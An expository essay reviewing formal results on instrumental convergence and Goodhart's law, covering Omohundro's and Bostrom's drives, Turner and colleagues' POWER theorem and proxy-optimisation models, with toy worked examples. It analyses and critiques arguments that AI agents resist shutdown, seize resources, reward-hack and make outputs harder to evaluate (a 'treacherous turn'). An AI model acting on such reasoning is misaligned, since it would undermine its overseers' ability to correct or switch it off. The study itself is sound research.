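# Formalising instrumental convergence and Goodhart's law: what the theorems kept and lost

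## The two informal arguments and the mathematics used to restate them

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, serve a wide range of final goals (things an agent pursues for their own sake), so many agents are likely to pursue them. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimises it. Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI now rests on these two ideas. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect that a capable system will resist control almost whatever its goal, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect trouble from a goal that is only slightly wrong. Both began informally, instrumental convergence as a short conference paper and Goodhart's law as a joke about monetary policy. Since 2016 researchers have restated them as definitions and theorems, which requires making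 explicit a number of assumptions that prose can leave unstated.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His argument is easiest to follow in the ten-minute *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which uses a chess-playing robot as its main example.

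He starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether it was built with neural networks or theorem provers. Such a system gains from rewriting its own software, since it would benefit from a faster algorithm for the rest of its existence. But a careless rewrite might alter the goal and so undermine everything the system does afterwards. The system therefore has reason to write its goal down explicitly as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Finally, it has reason to protect the utility function from change, because a chess robot that comes to value something else will win fewer games.

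The same reasoning leads to self-protection. A robot that has been switched off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play chess rates that outcome as very bad and will act to prevent it. Finally, having more space, time, free energy and matter helps with almost any goal, and a goal like playing chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument for self-protection to a conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when switched off, then it should try to stay on. This is hard to fault, but it covers only one goal and one switch. The step to resources relies on the phrase "almost all goals" without any count of goals to support it. Omohundro also allowed exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have reason to change its utility function if the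 function refers to its own stored value, if it takes up so much storage that deleting part of it would be worthwhile, or if adding a taste for revenge would make the agent's threats credible to rivals.

Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the drives as a thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. His example is that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, though filing them serves many human goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise the chance of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. The five he names are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology, and resources.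 He also proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that high intelligence does not guarantee benign goals, and that even a harmless-sounding goal may call for harmful means.

Bostrom hedged much more than summaries of him tend to. An agent may have reason to change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock. Bostrom also did not think that every agent has strong reason to become perfectly consistent, as Omohundro's argument suggests. A clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs, but an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by having them. Agents may gain too little from expansion to justify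 it if they lack efficient technology or if equally powerful rivals have already claimed the resources.

The alarming version of the argument applies to the special case of a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can acquire more resources while giving up almost nothing. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could then lead the agent to acquire resources without limit. After making the paperclips, it could keep using resources to recount them as long as no other action offered higher expected utility. Bostrom concludes that an agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to remove threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

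Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the word "power" plays little part in either paper. Later writers used it to cover survival, resources, information and the rest, reasoning that each adds to an agent's ability to achieve its goals. This gave theorists a single quantity to define.

### Three claims inside one thesis

In his sentence, Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would help them. In his conclusion about the digits of pi, he also infers how far they will go to do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these ideas into three claims, each stronger than the last.

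- Goal Realization: some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

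Goal Realization is close to common sense, since money, for example, helps with most of what people want. Goal Pursuit does not follow from it, because an agent can have several goals and may refuse to trade one for another. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far the pursuit goes. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few commit serious crimes for it, and even fewer would want to rule the world if given the chance.

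The example shows a gap in the inference, which is all Thorstad needs. It is weak evidence about machines, because a person's scruples come from a history that an artificial agent need not share, as the orthogonality thesis was meant to point out. But Thorstad is right that anyone who wants to derive catastrophe from instrumental convergence must establish the third claim, and that support for the first does not establish it. He argues that the published theorems do not establish it either.

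### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each country targeted the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash explained some of the breakdown, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets.

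At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it for control. He later called this a humorous, throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis, in an account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The Reserve Bank of Australia lists two papers by Goodhart from the conference, and Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces the line to one of them, "Problems of Monetary Management".

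Goodhart does supply a two-part mechanism after the fact. First, people whose behaviour the target governs have an incentive to change that behaviour to meet it. He says this is the core of the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people will change their behaviour when a government changes how it controls them. Second, the authorities like to be seen to hit a target they have announced, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when somebody manipulates the figures.

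The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, which its journal put online as *'Improving ratings'* (2009), was about the audit of British universities. Her wording drops the economics and extends Goodhart's claim from a statistical regularity that fails when used for control to any measure used as a target.

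The version of Goodhart's law that matters for AI is broader still, because it doesn't require anyone to react to the target. Thorstad recounts the case of a system whose task was to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick, and it learned to stand the red brick upright and let it fall. Similarly, if the goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to make its internal register of games won as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. Later authors distinguish several mechanisms that the slogan covers. In all these cases, an agent maximises one quantity while its designer cares about another.

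### States, policies and visits

Much of the formal work on both arguments models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action.

For example, a patrol robot might have three states: in the lab, in the yard, or off. From the lab it can stay, go to the yard, or switch itself off. From the yard it can only return to the lab. Once off, it stays off. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Since the robot has more than one option only in the lab, it has three policies: stay in the lab, go back and forth between the lab and the yard, or switch off.

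A reward function assigns a number to each state. The discount rate γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = ½, a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed. The value of a policy is the sum of the discounted rewards from following it.

One can compute that sum by adding up rewards step by step, or by counting the discounted visits to each state first and then multiplying each count by that state's reward. If the robot starts in the lab and goes back and forth, it is in the lab at steps 0, 2, 4, …, which gives 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted visits. It is in the yard at steps 1, 3, 5, …, which gives ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3, and it is never off. The list (4/3, 2/3, 0), for lab, yard and off, is the visit distribution of that policy. The list is (2, 0, 0) for staying put and (1,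 0, 1) for switching off. Each list adds up to 2. In general the total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, and policies differ only in how they divide it among the states.

Now write the rewards as a list r in the same order, and the visit distribution as f. Every discounted visit to a state earns that state's reward, so

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … = f · r

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through and the dot product f · r means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If transitions are random, f holds expected visits and the equation still stands. With rewards of 1 for the lab, 3 for the yard and 0 for being off, going back and forth is worth 4/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 + 0 = 10/3.

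This algebra splits value into a list of visits, which depends on the environment, the policy and the discount rate, and a list of rewards, which depends only on the goal. A theorist can therefore hold the attainable visit distributions fixed and vary the rewards, as Turner and colleagues do to study instrumental convergence. To study Goodhart's problem, she can compare how two reward lists, the one the designer wants and the one the agent gets, rank the same visits.

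The second comparison needs three terms. The true objective is what the designer wants maximised, the proxy is the measure the agent optimises instead, and the discrepancy is the proxy minus the true objective. If the rewards of 1, 3 and 0 represent what the robot's owner wants, but a faulty sensor in the lab credits the robot with 4 for each step there, the proxy is (4, 3, 0) and the discrepancy is (3, 0, 0). Because value is a dot product, the discrepancy in a policy's value is the dot product of its visits and the discrepancy in rewards.

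| Policy | Visits to lab, yard, off | True value | Proxy value | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Back and forth | 4/3, 2/3, 0 | 10/3 | 22/3 | 4 |
| Stay in the lab | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The proxy rises with every row of the table, while the true value rises from 1 to 10/3 and then falls to 2. An owner who compared only the first two policies would think the sensor a good guide, but the problem appears when the robot goes on to maximise the proxy. The discrepancy in this example is a known list of numbers. A designer who knew it could simply subtract it from the proxy, so researchers often treat the discrepancy as a random quantity and study how its distribution affects the outcome.

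### What to ask of each theorem

Tarsney's complaint about the earlier theorems on power is that they make fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and substantial ones about its situation, when the thesis they are meant to support speaks of wide ranges of both. One can put the complaint as a set of questions, and they apply to theorems about proxies just as well:

1. Which goals does the result range over, and how does it weight them?
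2. What must the environment be like?
3. How does the agent choose?
4. What exactly does the result conclude?

Whether staying on is best for most goals can depend entirely on how the goals are weighted. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to the robot's three states. Switching off is the best policy under the two that assign 3 to being off, and some way of staying on is best under the other four. If all six count equally, staying on is best for most goals. If the owner chose the rewards so that the robot would switch off, the four that favour staying on hardly matter. The range of goals is also restricted, because a reward function on states cannot express everything one might want. For example, no assignment of numbers to lab, yard and off makes the simple plan "visit the yard exactly once, then stay in the lab" the single best one.

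The environment matters as much. If the door to the yard is locked, the robot can only stay in the lab or switch off, and staying on is best under three of the six assignments, which is no longer a majority. So a finding that most goals favour survival may depend on what the agent can do while it survives, and one has to ask whether the real situation gives the agent similar options.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to approach the rational agent of economics. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as their formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and leave it to future work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn. When the goal is a proxy, optimising it perfectly can produce a worse true outcome than settling for less. A patrol robot that perfectly optimises its proxy stays in the lab, but one that settled for a proxy value of 7 could go back and forth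 and give its owner the best true outcome available.

Finally, a theorem's conclusion can sound stronger than it is. For instrumental convergence, Thorstad's three claims provide a scale of strength. "Staying on is best under four assignments out of six" is at the weakest level, because it is a statement about goals and does not establish what any agent will do. Results on Goodhart's law need a separate scale. The robot that maximises the faulty sensor reading gives its owner 2 where 10/3 was possible, which is a loss but still twice what the owner would get from a robot that switched itself off.

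## Resource-allocation models: what happens to whatever the goal leaves out

The goal of Omohundro's chess robot leaves out everything except chess. Several formal models similarly describe an agent with limited resources and a goal that leaves out part of what people value. Some come from work on instrumental convergence and others from work on faulty proxies, but their results all depend on the fact that whatever the goal omits still uses resources the agent could put toward the goal.

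### A region outside the goal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to answer people who doubted Omohundro. One of them, the physicist Frank Tipler, argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

The model divides a finite universe into separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines or know-how, and it decides which of them to commit to each region. Committing more resources to a region makes more actions available there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones, and whatever is left or produced returns to the pool. Regions can affect one another only through this pool.

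The agent halts after some number of steps. Each region has a utility function that scores its final state, and the agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total score. The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. In that case, anything it does there is only a means to something elsewhere.

The main theorem depends on what a region costs to exploit and what it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action within one region that returns, at every step, all the resources the agent put in, and at some step returns something extra. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and suppose also that:

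- the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent is not using elsewhere;
- the extra resources are enough to carry out some plan for the rest of the universe;
- that plan scores higher than anything the agent could achieve in the rest of the universe without extra resources.

Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region at least once.

The proof is short. A strategy that takes nothing from the region has to manage the rest of the universe without the region's resources, so it scores no more there than the best unaided plan. Taking the cheap lunch and using the resources it yields scores higher than that plan. The region's own final state adds the same constant to both totals, so a strategy that takes nothing is not optimal.

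Another theorem covers an agent that cares about the region, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 100 to the agent without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by only 20 to the agent, the gain of 30 outweighs any loss there, and every optimal strategy still takes some of the region's resources. If they differ by 50, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might leave the region alone.

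The conclusion requires only one action that yields a new resource, and that action need not damage anything. An agent that collected some rainwater from one roof would satisfy it, so the conclusion does not imply that the agent strips the region.

The definition of a cheap lunch also requires every step to return the resources that went into it. This is stricter than the explanation Benson-Tilsen and Soares give, in which a cheap lunch only has to return what it used eventually. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later. The theorem as they state it doesn't cover a solar panel or a conquest that uses more than it returns at first. One could probably extend the proof to such investments, as long as the agent can spare the resources in the meantime.

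### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's illustrative toy world gives a much more drastic result. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X, to gain one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to maximise the number of 1s, weighted by region.

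Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. Region h starts as 101 and has weight zero, and region g starts as 000 and has a positive weight. The agent burns all three bits in h and uses the energy to turn g into 111. The pattern in h doesn't matter to the agent, because burning a 1 yields as much energy as burning a 0.

In general, if the other regions all have positive weight and start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. Suppose a strategy left two bits in h unburned. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could have done better by burning one of them and fixing that 0. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned a bit outside h for energy, and it would have done better to burn one in h.

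When h has a positive weight, every optimal strategy burns its bits or sets them to 1, again with at most one exception. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave h alone, whatever its values are, which is slightly too strong. If h starts out as all 1s and has the highest weight, burning any bit there loses more value than the energy can gain elsewhere, so the agent leaves h unchanged. It does so only because h already looks the way the agent wants. If the people living in h preferred 101 to 111, a high weight on h would not help them.

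Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who would naturally give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into the region. This is a fair reply to the worry that the agent ignores people, but it assumes that the agent scores the region by the right things.

Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer. An agent that cares nothing for people will unsurprisingly treat them badly, but the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including ones that do care. For those agents, the theorem implies only that they will take resources from a region when the gain elsewhere is large enough, and most people think such transfers are sometimes right. Nothing in the model shows that the transfers would be large enough to disempower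 humanity, as Thorstad's third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, requires.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do make clear what Tipler would have to show, which is that exploiting Earth takes more resources than it yields. Otherwise an agent will use both Earth and space, even though space contains far more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find Tipler's condition implausible, since each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day and plant and animal matter holds about ten times that amount. They give a similar answer to those who expect machines to trade with us. In the model, the agent trades for as long as trade yields more than force does, so the hope depends on the agent not being much stronger than humanity. The theorem shows which facts about the real world matter for both answers, but those facts have to be estimated separately.

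The model also has little bearing on survival, the other half of Omohundro's argument. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so nothing can destroy it unless the modeller adds a special state in which the agent's actions stop having effects. Tarsney objects to assumptions about the agent's situation, including the separate regions and the rules for producing resources.

### A proxy that names only some of what matters

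A designer who gives the human region a high weight still has to tell the agent what makes the region go well, and will probably forget something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that such gaps are fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering. Contracts between people also have gaps, which people fill by considering what their community regards as wrong, but an agent with only a reward function does not do this.

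*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the point as a theorem. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's true utility rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L, and rises with each of those. A resource constraint links all the attributes, so once the resources run out, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent starts from the present state and raises the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows.

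If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise the proxy again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is not surprising and may not even be bad. The harm depends on what the person loses when those attributes are at their floors.

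Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with a + b = 10, and the proxy measures only a. The agent then moves everything into a. The table compares how this affects two people, one whose true utility is ln a + ln b and one whose true utility is √a + √b.

| a | b | ln a + ln b | √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
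| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 | 3.19 |
| approaching 10 | approaching 0 | falls without limit | approaches 3.16 |

Both people gain at first, when a is scarce, and both do best at the even split. After that, one person's loss has no limit, while the other loses less than a third of the best possible value. A third person whose utility was a + b would lose nothing. The agent behaves identically in all three cases, so only the shape of the person's utility determines whether the loss is catastrophic or moderate.

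The catastrophe occurs because the total loss from reducing b to zero is infinite when the value of b is logarithmic. With a square root, the total loss is finite, even though the marginal value of b also grows without limit as b approaches zero. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't explain the catastrophe. The logarithm describes a loss like a world running out of oxygen, while the square root describes one like a newspaper dropping its crossword.

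The general theorem has two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility u, the states that are both feasible and worth at least u to the person form a compact set, which here means a closed set that does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The third person's utility, a + b, violates this condition if attributes can be negative, because a = 1,000 and b = −990 is feasible and as good as any other feasible state. The second condition is that the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. When both hold, optimising any such proxy eventually brings true utility below u. Since u can be any level, the loss can be as large as you like if the floor is low enough.

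This is because compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy value. Lowering an omitted attribute of that state slightly, and using the freed resources to raise a named one, gives a new state with a higher proxy value. No state worth at least u has a proxy value that high, so the new state must be worth less than u. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore also end up in a state worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is some proxy and some path of optimisation along which the person's utility keeps returning to at least u.

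Square roots fail the condition on the floor. The amount of b can't go below zero, and at zero the person's utility is still 3.16, so no proxy can drive utility any lower.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is of this milder kind. A recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, true utility is 16. Shifting resources until all four stand at 5 raises it to 20. Fully optimising an equally weighted proxy then brings revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and the other two to zero. True utility falls to about 14.1, which leaves users worse off than at the start, but not arbitrarily so.

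### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can rise if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. The designer writes the proxy by taking the person's true utility and fixing the omitted attributes at their present values. While those attributes keep these values, the proxy equals true utility, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. However, the agent has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. The method can also achieve very little. With a = 1 and b = 9, holding b fixed leaves no resources to increase a, so the agent can do nothing useful.

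The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy as the world changes. But an agent free to waste resources might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it names, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only to spend the resources on a named one. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy names the J most sensitive attributes, any efficient improvement in the proxy that stays close enough to the present state also improves true utility.

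With logarithmic utility, the sensitivities of a and b are 1/a and 1/b. At a = 1 and b = 9, the designer should name a, which is nine times as sensitive as b. As a rises, the gap between the sensitivities narrows until they are equal at the even split, where optimisation should stop. The agent must move slowly enough for the person to notice when that point is near. The designer can combine both remedies by repeatedly naming the most and least sensitive attributes and holding the others fixed. The process then converges to the best feasible state.

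The designer doesn't need a complete specification of human values for this, but she still has to know which attributes matter most at the moment and be able to put any of them into a proxy when needed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure, and a designer who can't measure it can't tell the agent to raise it.

Another approach is to limit the agent instead of improving the proxy. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with very little of that information will still improve on the present situation. In the two-attribute example, an agent that could raise *a* from 1 to no more than 6 would lift logarithmic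 utility from 2.20 to 3.18, close to the best possible.

### Effort moved from unmeasured to measured qualities

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the tasks an employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue that reward hacking (scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the designer wanted) is a permanent feature of any evaluation that leaves out some of the qualities that matter.

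In this model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities of its output, with diminishing returns to each. The designer gives quality i a weight wᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of the qualities and gives each of those a weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if it gave each evaluated quality the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and each unevaluated one the weight (1 − λ)wᵢ.

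An agent divides 10 units of effort between two qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it and each with a true weight of 1. The ideal split is 5 and 5, worth 4.47 as before. If the evaluation covers only one quality, with r = 1 and λ = ½, the agent's weights are 1 and ½. Because the qualities are square roots, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, spending 8 units on the measured quality and 2 on the other. The result is worth 4.24, about 5 per cent less than the ideal. With λ = 0.9, it is worth 3.46.

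Wang and Huang's first proposition generalises the example. Every unmeasured quality gets less effort than it ideally should, and the designer ends up with less true value. The full result requires the first bit of effort on each quality to be valuable enough that neither the agent nor the designer would give any quality no effort at all. Otherwise both might put all the effort into the same measured quality, and neither would lose anything.

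The paper presents its result as following from a few axioms that no alignment researcher should deny, such as limited resources and incomplete evaluation. But it separately assumes a formula for the agent's weights, and that formula already contains most of the conclusion. An agent that gives unmeasured qualities a smaller share of the weight will give them a smaller share of its effort. The proposition gives the direction of the distortion but not its size.

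Wang and Huang also offer an index, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's, which they say can predict the distortion before deployment. Their corollary wrongly implies that a measured quality will get too little effort whenever the evaluation weights it less than the designer does. If r is 0.9 instead of 1 in the example above, the agent still spends 7.8 units on the measured quality, well above the ideal 5, because its weight on the unmeasured quality is even further below the designer's.

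The second proposition concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check (whether the agent used it properly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. A budget of five checks per tool would then cover at most 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. So, if all pairs interact, coverage falls towards zero when the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

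Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion must grow as coverage falls, and they cite their first proposition as support. That proposition only compares a single system with its ideal and does not show how the distortion changes with coverage. In the square-root example, extended to many qualities with the same weights and λ = ½, the loss is about 5 per cent when the evaluation covers half of the qualities, 3.5 per cent when it covers a tenth and 0.5 per cent when it covers a hundredth. An agent that was not evaluated at all would behave ideally, because halving every weight does not change its choices. The model assumes that the agent follows the designer's priorities, in the correct proportions, wherever it is not evaluated, an assumption that Omohundro and Bostrom would not accept.

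In Wang and Huang's propositions, the agent takes the evaluation as given. They also conjecture that above some capability threshold the agent will spend part of its effort making its output harder to evaluate, and that beyond this threshold a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off. They connect this with Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. The argument needs extra assumptions about how evaluation degrades, and they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation behaves in the way needed to produce such a threshold.

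### Assumptions the models share

None of these papers derives the agent's indifference from how people build or train agents. In the two-attribute example, it matters a great deal that the weight on b is exactly zero. An agent that maximised ln a + 0.01 ln b would stop with b at about 0.1, leaving the person with logarithmic utility at a utility of about −0.02 instead of an unbounded loss. But an agent that maximised a + 0.01b would still drive b to zero. A small weight on b protects it only if b's marginal value to the agent rises as b becomes scarce.

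Even a goal that includes everything that matters can fail if it weights those things wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. If the goal sets the wrong trade-off between them, the agent can sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as possible.

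The models also assume that the omitted part is useful as a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this an explicit condition on the region. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build it into the constraint, where more of any attribute always uses up something that another could use. Some things people value don't compete in this way. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that economists who study workers with several tasks distinguish cases where effort on one task makes another harder from cases where it makes the other easier. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, an agent rewarded only for accuracy will also produce coherence. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but they expect some distortion to remain as long as the links are imperfect.

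Finally, nobody in the basic models resists the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can represent other people only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, and it assumes that the agent can predict those responses. Resistance could make exploiting a region take too many resources, but then there would be no cheap lunch and the theorem would not apply. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, a person can change the agent's proxy or switch the agent off, but the guarantee depends on the agent not interfering. Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to interfere.

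## The 2021 theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

"Almost any goal" is a claim about proportions, and Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which first appeared in 2019 and reached its general form in 2021. They proved that, in environments with the right kind of symmetry, the best policy keeps the agent running and its options open for at least half of all reward functions. Much of the difficulty lies in defining "half" when there are infinitely many reward functions.

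### A world with eight states

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small world in which each action has only one possible outcome. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a state it can never leave. That last state, called Off here, can represent being shut down.

Going left takes the agent to an entrance hall, L0, and from there to either of two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 as long as it likes, but from L2 it must move to L1. The right side has the same layout, with a hall R0 and rooms R1 and R2, so it offers every option the left side does, plus the option of staying in R2.

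### Defining and computing POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A prisoner has little power because most goals are out of reach. For a single reward function, the optimal value of a state s, written V\*(s), is the value of following the best policy from s. Averaging V\*(s) over a distribution of reward functions gives a rough measure of how much the agent could achieve from s across different goals.

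This average has two defects. It includes the reward for being in s at the outset, which the agent can't influence, and it usually grows without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues subtract the initial reward and rescale what is left:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The result is on the same scale as the rewards. It is the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step on, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

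Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In Off, the agent collects the same reward at every step, so the POWER of Off is the average of one such number, ½. In R1, the agent can choose the better of two rooms and stay there. The larger of two such numbers averages ⅔, so the POWER of R1 is ⅔.

If L1 has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If L2 has the higher reward, the best the agent can do is alternate between the two, starting with L2. In both cases, the weighted reward per step is the larger of the two rewards plus γ times the reward of L1, all divided by 1 + γ. Averaging this gives L1's value in the table.

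| State | Best use of the options there | POWER | POWER at γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Remain | ½ | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay | ⅔ | 0.67 |

The POWER of L1 falls from ⅔ to about 0.58 as γ goes from 0 to 1. An agent that values only the next step's reward loses nothing by being on the left, since it can reach either room in one step, but a patient agent is worse off there because it can be in L2 at most every other step.

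An older measure, called empowerment, uses information theory. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could observe n steps from now. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose n, and they give an example in which the answer is different for odd and even n. Empowerment can also give two states the same score when one gives the agent much finer control over its path. POWER avoids both problems because it depends on the whole discounted future.

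If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, large changes in POWER therefore come from moves that it can't immediately undo.

In this theory, one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. By this standard, walking past the off switch counts as power-seeking compared with pressing it. The term includes much milder behaviour here than in most discussions of AI risk.

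### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The values in the table hold for one distribution of rewards. If the distribution instead always assigns a reward of 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off has a POWER of 1, while L1 and R1 have a POWER of 0 because the agent can't reach Off from either. So whether R1 has more POWER than Off depends on the distribution. Choosing the uniform distribution would invite the objection that nobody's goals are drawn from it.

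Turner and colleagues instead compare each distribution of reward functions with the versions of it produced by permuting which states get which rewards. Together, these versions make up the distribution's orbit. The orbit of the distribution that always rewards Off has eight members, one for each state that could get the reward. R1 has more POWER than Off in the two that reward R1 or R2. Off has more in one, and both have a POWER of 0 in the other five.

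A single reward function counts as a distribution that always produces it, so individual reward functions have orbits too. The six ways of assigning 3, 1 and 0 to the patrol robot's lab, yard and off states form one orbit. At the other extreme, if every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member.

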